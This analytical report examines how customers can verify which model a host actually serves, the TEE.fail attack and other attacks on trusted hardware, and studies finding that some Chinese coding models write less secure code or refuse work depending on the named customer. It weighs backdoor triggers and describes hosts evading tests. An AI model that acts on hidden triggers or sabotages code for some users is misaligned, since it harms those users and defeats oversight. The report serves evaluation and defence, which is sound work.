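Even when hosts run a model correctly, their services differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that in late 2025 most of the hosts of open-weight models it studied charged within 5 per cent of the developer's price, but their speeds and the longest text they accepted varied widely. Some hosts returned an empty answer marked as a success. The researchers work for a company that sells routing between hosts, so they benefit from showing that the choice of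 host matters. They did not test which weights each host ran.

The strongest evidence of outright substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints that claimed to offer GPT, Gemini or DeepSeek models, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent, while the resellers' versions scored about 37 per cent. These sellers don't disclose where they send requests, so the result is weak evidence about a company like Amazon. Services of this kind had been used in 187 academic papers.

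### Why outside tests fall short

A dishonest host can defeat most tests of its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the answers of full-precision models from those of 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. The distance test worked better on large models, but when the host sent only a fifth of requests to a quantised copy, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest host. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

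The evidence is better when the host also returns log probabilities, the scores the model gave to the tokens it chose. Small changes to the weights alter these scores, but so do changes in hardware and software. Hosts can withhold them, and Bedrock didn't provide them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

Newer tests still infer the model from samples of its answers, and a host can change what it runs the next day. The fingerprint in *KBF* did not flag any of the quantised GLM-4.7 hosts, which its designers count as a strength because they want to detect a different model, not a compressed one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts, using 16 models from ten families.

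### From a published file to a checked answer

When a model's weights are open, a customer can compare their fingerprints instead of comparing answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models inside TEEs, has built a service around this. Weights load after the machine has started, so Tinfoil measures their fingerprint at startup, along with the code that will enforce it.

The fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, which summarises a very large file in one short hash. Tinfoil's software divides the file into 4-kilobyte blocks and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It then packs each group of 128 hashes into a new block, hashes that, and repeats until one hash is left, the root *r*. Changing any weight changes its block's hash, then the hash above it, and so on up to *r*. The tree adds 1/128 + 1/128² + …, or about 0.8 per cent, to the size of the file. The computer can check one block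 by following its path to the root, without reading the rest of the file.

Tinfoil's *Model weights* uses Google's Gemma 4 as its example, in the version with 31 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight it takes up about 62 gigabytes, or 15 million blocks. If a hospital used it, the chain would run as follows:

1. Google publishes the weights on Hugging Face, where every version has its own identifier. Tinfoil picks one version, so a later change to the page has no effect.
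2. Tinfoil's open-source tool downloads the files, packs them into a read-only disk image and computes *r*, which begins `0900ca6b`.
3. Tinfoil puts *r* in a public configuration file, along with the hash of the serving software and the command that starts it. Let *c* be the hash of this file.
4. An automated process computes the measurement, *m\**, that a machine with this configuration should have, and publishes it in a log that accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones.
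5. The machine starts with *c* among its start-up instructions. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and those instructions, giving *m*, and signs a report that contains *m* and the server's public key.
6. When vLLM loads the weights, the operating system hashes every block and compares it with *r*. If one bit differs, vLLM gets an error instead of the block.
7. The hospital's software checks the processor's signature, confirms that *m* = *m\** and that the server's key is the one in the report, and only then sends the prompt.

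If Tinfoil swapped in a 4-bit copy of Gemma, *r* would change, which would change *c* and *m*, so the hospital's software would not connect. If a dishonest administrator replaced the file on disk without changing the configuration, the model would fail to load. A host can still serve the smaller copy, but it has to publish a new fingerprint.

Almost all of Tinfoil's overhead comes from loading the model. By Tinfoil's own measurements, reading the files from a fast disk takes about 80 per cent longer, but this usually happens only once each time the server starts, and inference then runs at full speed. Packing the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2 took 13 minutes.

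With closed models, a fingerprint would show a hospital only that it was getting the same Claude or GPT model as yesterday. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a partial substitute for published weights. An auditing program inside a TEE runs benchmarks on the secret weights and signs the scores together with the weights' hash. This could also suit a company like Harvey, which might want to show clients how its version of K3 performs without releasing the weights.

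### Where the chain can break

The client automatically checks that the machine matches Tinfoil's published release, but not that the release contains Google's weights. To check the weights, someone has to run the packing tool on the Hugging Face files and compare the roots, though one person can do this for everyone. The model's name doesn't show which weights are running, because the host types it into the start-up command as a label.

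A host that measured only the weights could still use the wrong temperature or accept only shorter texts, and customers would see the kinds of errors that Moonshot traced. Tinfoil's configuration file includes the start-up command and the hash of the serving software, so a customer can at least see which settings the host uses. Those settings can still be wrong, as the engineer with the genuine K2 weights discovered.

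Someone must also read the server's code, because attestation certifies only which program is running, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out. Listing a program in a public log lets people inspect it but doesn't ensure that anyone has. The weights' fingerprint depends on the same review. *Attestable Audit* notes that customers trust the hash a server reports only because they trust the code that computed it.

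A gateway can send a request somewhere other than the machine the customer checked. OpenPcc encrypts the prompt with that machine's own key, so no other machine can read it. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* instead describes a client that checks a router running in its own TEE, and the router then checks the machine that runs the model. The router's measured code contains a fixed list of which public code repository supplies each model.

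However, the router accepts the latest release from that repository, so Tinfoil could publish different weights under the same model name without changing the router's measurement. A client that checked only the router would not catch this, but the release would leave a permanent public record, so a customer who watched the log would find out. Customers can also ask the router which release it is using for each model. The router counts tokens and sends the totals, without the text, to Tinfoil's billing system. A similar counter might help Moonshot audit the tokens that Amazon sells, if both companies could check its code.

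For closed models, *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested a measured gateway that gives the client a signed record of each request it forwards. The gateway worked on all 30 live requests to a service labelled GPT-5.5. The record can expose a reseller that diverts requests, but the client must still trust the provider about which weights produced the answer.

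Like the clinic's exchange, the whole chain also depends on the secrecy of the processor's signing key.

### What outsiders can check elsewhere

Apple's PCC has many more users than any of these. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) specifies Blackwell GPUs, so at least one large cloud has put that generation's confidential mode to commercial use, though for Apple and not on machines that anyone can rent.

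Before an Apple device sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and looks for the server's software in a public log. Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish every binary and give security researchers access to live machines. It also keeps a record of the Google hardware in use that can be verified with a public key, and it requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for the components that could leak data. These measures address much of OpenPcc's objection to Apple vouching for itself. But Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so users cannot set a stricter policy. Apple's models are also closed, so there are no published weights to compare.

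*OpenPcc* found no source code or binaries that outsiders could inspect for Google's own service, Private AI Compute. Confident Security's framework goes further than the others on anonymity. Its announcement on the Cloud Security Alliance's site describes a scheme that keeps payments and the timing of requests from revealing who the customer is.

| Service | Who vouches for the hardware | What outsiders can inspect | Can they match the weights to a public file? |
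|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPcc prototype | Intel and Nvidia | Source code, but no reproducible machine image yet | No |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia | Source code, a reproducible machine image and a log of releases | Yes, for open models |
| Apple's PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, Nvidia and Google | Binaries, a log of releases and research machines | No |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD for processors, Google for its AI chips | Neither source code nor binaries | No |
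| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's descriptions and a review of Nitro's design | No |

Bedrock's customers cannot check whether the K3 files Amazon loads match the ones Moonshot published. If Amazon gave customers signed measurements of Mantle, those measurements could cover open weights without revealing secrets, because the weights are already public.

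## TEE.fail and the limits of trusted hardware

When a hospital's software checks a confidential machine before sending a prompt, the check relies on the secrecy of a signing key inside the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik LLC announced TEE.fail, an attack they had used to extract such a key from a fully updated Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

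The attack requires controlling the server's operating system and opening the server to fit an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the signals passing through. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost of tapping memory this way at about $170,000, but they built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. An outside hacker would rarely have both kinds of access, but the company that owns the server always does, and a TEE is supposed to keep that company out.

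The researchers got different things from the three manufacturers' products:

- **Intel:** On fifth-generation Xeon processors, they took the key that vouches for attestation reports. It serves both TDX and SGX, an older feature that protects single programs.
- **AMD:** On Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's attestation key. AMD had added a feature that hides even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't stop someone who taps the memory itself.
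- **Nvidia:** They did not break into a GPU. Once they could forge the processor's report, they presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran the work with no protection at all.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Someone who taps the connection between the processor and the memory modules sees only ciphertext. The encryption can be written as

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*),

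where *m* is the content, *a* is the address where the processor stores it, and *K* is a secret key. Including the address makes the same content look different in two places. Nothing else varies, however, so if the processor writes to one address twice, the two ciphertexts are equal exactly when the two contents are equal.

A watcher who can't decrypt anything can therefore still tell when a value repeats at the same address. If an address only ever holds "yes" or "no", the watcher sees two ciphertexts, and learning the answer once reveals it every other time. Long passages of a patient's notes rarely repeat at the same address, so they reveal little. But cryptographic programs often process a secret key in small pieces with few possible values, so repetition can expose the key.

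Intel's earlier SGX for PCs avoided this weakness by mixing a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so repeated content was encrypted differently each time. However, that version could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues say the server version gave up this safeguard to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the chips stay in use.

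### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker with an attestation key can do more harm than one who reads a single patient's prompt from memory, because the key lets them make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, and they no longer need the interposer.

In the clinic's exchange, a host with a stolen key can sign a statement containing the client's random number, the approved measurement and the host's own public key. All the client's checks succeed, and the clinic encrypts the patient's note with the host's key, which lets the host read it.

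Services that add more steps to the verification process have the same problem. Tinfoil's design ties the fingerprint of the published weights to the machine's measurement, but a forged report can contain any measurement the host chooses. A host could therefore claim to run the official Kimi K3 while serving a smaller copy and recording every prompt. OpenPcc sends its evidence to Intel's checking service, but a forged report's signature would still trace back to a genuine Intel certificate. Refusing processors that lack recent fixes would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the researchers' machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status.

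An attacker who uses a stolen key on their own server still has to receive the client's traffic, so they can't read prompts that a hospital sends directly to Microsoft's cloud. The danger is greater when a gateway chooses the machine, or when anyone may add a machine to the network. Intel can revoke a key once it learns which machine the key came from, but a host that has extracted the key from its own server has no reason to report it.

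### Other attacks on Intel and AMD processors

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier attack from the same two universities. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) groups WireTap with Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and puts the cost of the interposers they used at between $50 and $1,000. Both attacks worked on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. TEE.fail showed that moving to DDR5 did not prevent this kind of attack.

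| Attack | Needs hands on the server? | Protection affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Yes | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Secrets worked out from encrypted memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Yes | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Yes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU protection indirectly | Intel's attestation keys, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines |
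| Fabricked (2026) | No | AMD SEV-SNP | Full access to a virtual machine's memory, and forged reports |
| BadFuse (2026) | No | AMD SEV-SNP on its first generation of chips | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |
| TDXRay (2026) | No | Intel TDX | Users' prompts |

Battering RAM tampers with memory, whereas WireTap only observes it. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, but KU Leuven said Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

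The attacks of 2026 matter more to customers of large clouds, because the host can carry them out entirely in software.

Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, uses malicious motherboard firmware to interfere with how an AMD processor sets up its protection at startup. The processor then reports that the setup succeeded when it didn't. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeded every time on Zen 5 processors and let the host read the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation report. AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and published patches for three generations of processors by April 2026. In the meantime, customers were exposed only to hosts that knew of the flaw.

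Patches help remote customers only if a host can't pretend to have installed them. AMD protects against this by giving each firmware version its own signing key. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root secret *s*₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ).

Firmware with security version *v* gets only a value derived from *s*ᵥ. An attacker who breaks version 3 can't compute *s*₄ and sign as version 4, because reversing the hash is infeasible. But an attacker who has the root secret can derive the key for every version, including ones AMD has not yet released.

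Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that root secret from a Milan processor, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then recovered the secret with a new attack, BadFuse. AMD replied that no action was necessary because BadFuse depends on the older flaw. This is unconvincing for a remote customer, who relies on the versioned keys to detect that a host has gone back to vulnerable firmware, because BadFuse defeats those keys. A cautious client could refuse Milan processors altogether.

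TDXRay (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs prompts without decrypting anything or forging a report. Before a model can process a prompt, the serving software tokenizes it, looking up fragments of the text in a table to turn them into numbers. TDX encrypts the table, but the host can still see which parts of memory the software is using, and these depend on the words. The attack worked on three recent generations of Intel server processors. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similarity of more than 90 per cent between the recovered prompts and the originals.

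Tokenization happens on the CPU, before the prompt reaches the GPU, so a confidential H100 or Blackwell chip does not prevent the leak. In November 2025 Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel and several companies that use confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

### The chip makers' reply, for three kinds of host

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on the day it became public. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had also declined to fix a method reported by a team that included the KU Leuven researchers.

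The chipmakers had published these limits before the attacks, so they broke no promise. They also partly choose which attacks to address. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different attack that required physical access, even though it lay outside AMD's threat model, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. New firmware could help against that attack, but fixing the memory encryption would require new hardware.

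How well the reply holds up depends on who the host is.

In a large cloud with guarded buildings, a technician who wanted to tap a hospital's server would have to find it among many thousands, get past the building's controls and open it without anyone noticing. The technician would also need control of the host software, which a big company can assign to other staff. These obstacles are strong protection against a rogue employee but much weaker against the company itself, or a government that can give it orders, since the company can send its own technicians. A hospital that fears either one is relying on the company's conduct again, as Bedrock's customers do.

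Guards don't protect against attacks that run in software. For those, the hospital needs to know that the host has installed AMD's patches and that the serving software hides its memory use on Intel machines.

A small GPU company may keep its servers in a building it shares with other firms, and the same few engineers may repair the machines and run the software on them. Any one of those engineers could then carry out an attack that costs under $1,000. Given the chip makers' reply, the hospital has to find out for itself who can open the servers and whether anyone would notice. The hospital does have a contract with a named company, so it can demand an audit and sue if something goes wrong.

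Some blockchain and AI networks let anyone add a server that passes attestation. The operator owns the machine, can open it at home and may profit from doing so. Operators are anonymous, so users don't know whom to sue. When chip vendors say physical attacks are out of scope, they are in effect saying that their product is unsuitable for these networks, where operators normally have physical access. Chuang and colleagues found that operators of such networks often dismissed hardware attacks as something for well-equipped laboratories, but the interposer is cheap enough to make that view hard to defend.

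The researchers tested three such systems. Secret Network is a blockchain that runs its contracts in SGX to keep their contents private. All its validators, the computers that process transactions, share one master key, so by extracting a single node's private key, the researchers could obtain the master key and read what the whole network was meant to hide. They also broke BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble Ethereum blocks, and applications built with dstack, Phala's software for running programs inside TDX. One of those applications was a chat interface for a language model, which a user might choose for privacy.

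### What an intact TEE leaves exposed

Even if nobody attacks the hardware, the host can see who sent each encrypted message, when, and how long it was, because it carries the traffic. If the server sends an answer as the model writes it, the size of each message can hint at the length of each word. Lee and colleagues note that attackers can infer things about a prompt from its length alone, and suggest grouping requests into standard lengths, which hides small differences but adds some processing. Gu and colleagues found a similar leak between the processor and the GPU, through unencrypted headers and transfer times.

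A TEE also does not stop bugs in the software it runs from leaking data. If a flaw in the serving program lets one customer's request pick up part of another's prompt, the program will leak that prompt even while the hardware protects the program from the host. The hospital's clients will keep accepting that version until someone changes the approved measurement.

The customer also has to trust the chip maker. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that TDX depends on Intel's supply chain and firmware, and SEV-SNP on AMD's security processor and key distribution infrastructure. Because the maker certifies the signing keys, a dishonest one could certify a key of its own and forge reports without touching a server. None of these researchers found any sign of that.

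Requiring attestation from a second manufacturer, as Apple does for its servers on Google's cloud, reduces dependence on a single manufacturer only if both reports come from the same machine. Otherwise, a host can combine a forged processor report with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

### Fixes for software, and proof of location

Customers can be protected against TDXRay without new chips, but Intel and AMD both leave that work to whoever writes the serving software. In its reply, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel advised developers to follow its guidance on side channels. In its own reply, *TDXRay* (2026), AMD called the techniques known and out of scope, and recommended that software avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

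A tokenizer can follow this advice by making its memory accesses look the same whatever the text, but this slows it down. Hornetz and colleagues call the overhead of their own version acceptable because the model's arithmetic still takes most of the time. Lee and colleagues disagree, reporting that the earlier defence made tokenization 53 to 369 times slower. Even a tuned version, which made it about 19 times slower, tripled the average wait for the first token.

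The alternative design keeps several shuffled copies of the table. Each lookup goes to a location that looks random, and the software must reshuffle a copy after a certain number of lookups. Because the table never changes, another copy can be used during the reshuffle. The GPU also starts on the beginning of a long prompt while the processor is still converting the rest. On a TDX machine with an H100, the prototype's wait for the first token matched the normal wait for three of the models tested, at prompt lengths typical of real services. The design still reveals the length of the prompt.

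There is no comparable fix for the interposer attacks. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for better memory encryption in 2026. Most current proposals instead let the client check who keeps the machine. Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The organisation that runs the servers reads each processor's unique identifier, *d*, from data that the chip maker has signed.
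2. It signs a certificate for each *d* and publishes the certificates.
3. When a client checks a machine, it carries out the usual attestation and then looks for a certificate from that organisation with the same *d*.

An outsider can't pass this check with a stolen key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. A forged report therefore leads back to the attacker's own *d*, which isn't on the organisation's list. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. A previous owner of second-hand hardware may have copied a key before selling the machine, so Sakurai suggests that organisations reset such keys when they install a server and withdraw certificates for machines they sell.

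Similar schemes differ mainly in who may vouch for a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud companies registered with AMD | Only AMD processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only Intel processors |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype, and only as good as the organisation's guards |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | The check takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds |
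| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that keeps a shared register | Costly inspections and a majority vote for each addition |

Intel already includes its version in its attestation software. Chuang and colleagues report that several decentralised networks have begun to check locations or to accept only listed processors. Apple similarly keeps a verifiable record of the Google hardware that serves its users.

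All these schemes assume that whoever vouches for a building is honest and guards it well. A large cloud can sign for its own servers, and customers who already trust its physical security then gain protection against impostors elsewhere. A small GPU company's signature adds little if customers are worried about the company's engineers, so an inspection by outsiders would be more useful. Anonymous operators can take part only if they let somebody verify where their machines are, which removes most of their anonymity.

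## Booz Allen's test of Chinese coding models

Suppose a hospital asks Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write a program that managers will use to create staff accounts. If the model runs on an American cloud, Alibaba doesn't see the request. If it runs inside an intact TEE, the cloud company doesn't see it either, and a fingerprint can show that the weights are the ones Alibaba published. The code the model writes may still have security holes.

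In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US defence and technology contractor, tested whether such holes depend on who the code is for. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), covers four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote nearly 450,000 lines of code in more than 2,800 trials, according to Booz Allen's press release of 5 June (Booz Allen, 2026). The report gives the total as about 460,000 lines.

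### Same task, different customer

The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* lists the eight tasks the researchers set. In four, the model wrote a program from scratch, such as a login system or an internal admin console. In three, it added a feature to existing software. In the last, it audited an application of about 700 lines in which the researchers had planted ten flaws.

Within each task, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction that software places before a user's request. The baseline prompt named no customer, and the main variant described an assistant that writes code for a US federal agency. Across all 27 versions, the customers included an American bank, a Chinese government ministry, a Uyghur human rights group and a football fan club. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, the researchers repeated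 key tests up to 15 times. They scored the resulting code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

In a separate test of refusals, Booz Allen wrote 20 requests from imagined US agencies, 11 involving China and nine involving Russia, mostly in matching pairs. In one pair, the first request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, and the second was for a tool to detect its Russian counterpart, Cozy Bear. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the kind of work, while one that refuses only the Chinese version is reacting to China.

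| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the customer was a US agency | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when it was for the US government, while Claude wrote safer code. The vulnerability of code from the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, didn't change. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out that Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude. This result fits poorly with Booz Allen's summary that Chinese models "produced less secure code in general".

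Booz Allen does not accuse the developers of sabotage. It saw no model insert a backdoor into code, says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

### An earlier result with DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike had published a similar finding on 20 November 2025. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 ordinary coding requests, then added a phrase describing the customer. Some phrases were neutral, such as "for a financial institution", and others named groups that Beijing opposes, such as Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. Lawfare reports that without such phrases DeepSeek wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers, against 16 per cent for a Western open model. When the request mentioned Tibet, DeepSeek's figure was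 27.2 per cent. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, severe flaws became up to 50 per cent more likely.

In response to one request, DeepSeek built a website for a Uyghur community centre without any login, so anyone could have opened its pages. The task was not political, and the request did not call for weaker security.

CrowdStrike's numbers also show how many trials a test like this needs. Let *p* be the share of flawed answers without the phrase, *q* the share with it, and *n* the number of answers in each group. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move the difference between the two shares, is

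√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* ).

With *p* = 0.19, *q* = 0.272 and 15 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so an 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 answers in each group, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the same difference becomes hard to attribute to chance.

### What Booz Allen's percentages can support

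Booz Allen scored flaws on its own scale instead of just counting flawed answers, so the formula gives only a rough idea of scale, but Booz Allen states no margin of error for its percentages. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 130 per cent but could easily explain DeepSeek's 5 per cent, and excluding DeepSeek would reduce "three of four" to two of four.

The researchers also scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs counted in the appendix (30 per cent) for vulnerabilities. Booz Allen attributes this to refusals, but even on the most politically sensitive tasks the five models refused only 35 per cent of the time on average, so something else probably accounts for many of the missing runs. If Qwen refused simple tasks for one customer but not for another, the remaining programs would differ in difficulty as well as in customer, which could distort the comparison.

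A more serious gap is that the published vulnerability chart compares code written for a US agency only with code written for no named customer. Qwen3-Coder may write worse code for Americans, or it may write worse code for any government agency, perhaps because it attempts something more elaborate. The researchers also ran a version for a Chinese government agency, which could separate these possibilities, but they published no vulnerability score for it.

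The refusal test has the better design, because the matching Russian versions are a real control, but its write-up is less careful. Booz Allen claims in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one in all cases, which contradicts the 8 per cent refusal rate for DeepSeek.

Booz Allen also has an interest in the outcome. It recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work and building better ways to test foreign models, and it says it has invested in tools for such tests. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

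### Heim's objection and the private copy

The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim objected that Booz Allen had accessed the models through hosted endpoints. Quantisation or wrong settings at a host can change a model's answers, and the host may also have added a filter.

Booz Allen listed "cloud API vs. locally hosted" among the factors it varied, and Help Net Security also reported that the trials used both. But the published results don't separate the two, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Qwen's 130 per cent came from a server run by Alibaba, another host's server or a copy on Booz Allen's own machines. Heim's objection therefore still holds as a criticism of the published results, whichever setup the company used.

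The objection weakens some results more than others. Bad quantisation would degrade Qwen's code for every customer, so it could make Qwen look worse than Claude. It would be unlikely to make the code worse only when a request mentioned the US agency, since requests with and without the agency went to the same model. The objection applies more strongly to the refusals, because a host can easily add a filter that rejects any request mentioning Taiwan.

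A test on one's own copy of the weights would go like this:

1. The testers download a fixed version of the weights and check its fingerprint.
2. They serve it at a known precision and reproduce some of the developer's published benchmark scores, to rule out mistakes in the setup.
3. They run every task with no added filter, changing only the customer.
4. They send the same requests to a commercial host.

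If the gap between customers appears at step 3, it comes from the weights and will appear on every host that serves them faithfully. If it appears only at step 4, the host is responsible, and the customer can switch to another one. Neither result would show why the weights behave as they do.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that one, and it first reproduced two of the company's benchmark results. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's API or other hosts may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

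Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of AI models, tested the customer effect on its own copy of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). It repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, in which users sign up and store a private secret, and built 190 apps for each named customer. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, an open benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.

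The apps for a US defence contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any logged-in user read everybody's secrets. Adding an instruction to write secure code did not help. The US contractor's apps were then 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

Hirundo's test is better evidence about one model than Booz Allen's, because Hirundo controlled the weights, compared an American customer with an equivalent Chinese one, and counted only flaws that an attack had exploited. The effect it found is also far smaller than Booz Allen's 130 per cent, although the two firms measured different things and Booz Allen doesn't specify which size of Qwen3-Coder it used.

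These are relative increases, so their strength as evidence depends on the starting rate. If 40 per cent of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19 per cent rise would take the American contractor's to about 48 per cent. With 190 apps on each side, that gap is only 1.5 standard errors, which chance produces fairly often. If the starting rate was 70 per cent, the same relative rise would be about 3 standard errors.

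### Censorship in the weights

Chinese law requires AI models to reflect "Core Socialist Values". Developers can comply by filtering what their own app or API accepts and returns, or by training the model itself to avoid certain subjects. An American host that runs the published weights doesn't get the developer's filter, but the effects of any such training remain in the model.

The training evidently has an effect. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, reports in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* that a study called R1dacted found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when the model was run locally. CEIAS also describes research in which Chinese models, when they did answer political questions, gave shorter replies that disputed the question, left out key facts or invented them. Communist Party slogans also appeared in DeepSeek's answers about culture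 and tourism. Hirundo tested a newer model, Qwen3.6, on its own set of politically sensitive questions and judged 89.8 per cent of the answers to be censored or aligned with the Party.

Booz Allen could observe some of this because DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax return a reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working towards its answer. When a request came from a Falun Gong organisation, DeepSeek's trace included the fact that the group is banned in China and the conclusion that it was better to decline. Kimi's final answers to such requests looked like polite ethical refusals, and references to Chinese law appeared only in the trace.

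American models show the influence too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported for Fortune on research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, were more favourable to Beijing when they answered in Chinese than when they answered in English. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it, because a model trained on Chinese text learns from a state-controlled press.

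### Four possible causes

The same gap between customers could come from a deliberate backdoor, from censorship training that spilled over into code, from weaker safety training, or from a fault in the host's copy. The causes predict different things:

| Cause | What it predicts | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoor | A gap in the weights, tied to a trigger somebody chose | Training records that pair the trigger with flawed code, or the same usable flaw every time |
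| Side effect of censorship training | A gap in the weights, largest for subjects the developer taught the model to avoid | A version from before that training has no gap, and undoing the training closes it |
| Weaker safety training | Flaws for all customers, with no special treatment for Americans | American, Chinese and Russian agencies get equally poor code |
| Fault in the host's copy | Results that vary from host to host | The problem disappears on a private copy |

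**Weaker safety training** explains the overall quality of the code better than it explains the gap. A model with little training in writing secure code would write uniformly sloppy code. Weaker training might also explain part of the contrast with Claude, which may have learned to take more care when it sees the word "government". But a model that simply hadn't learned to do this would show no change, like Kimi, whereas Qwen got worse.

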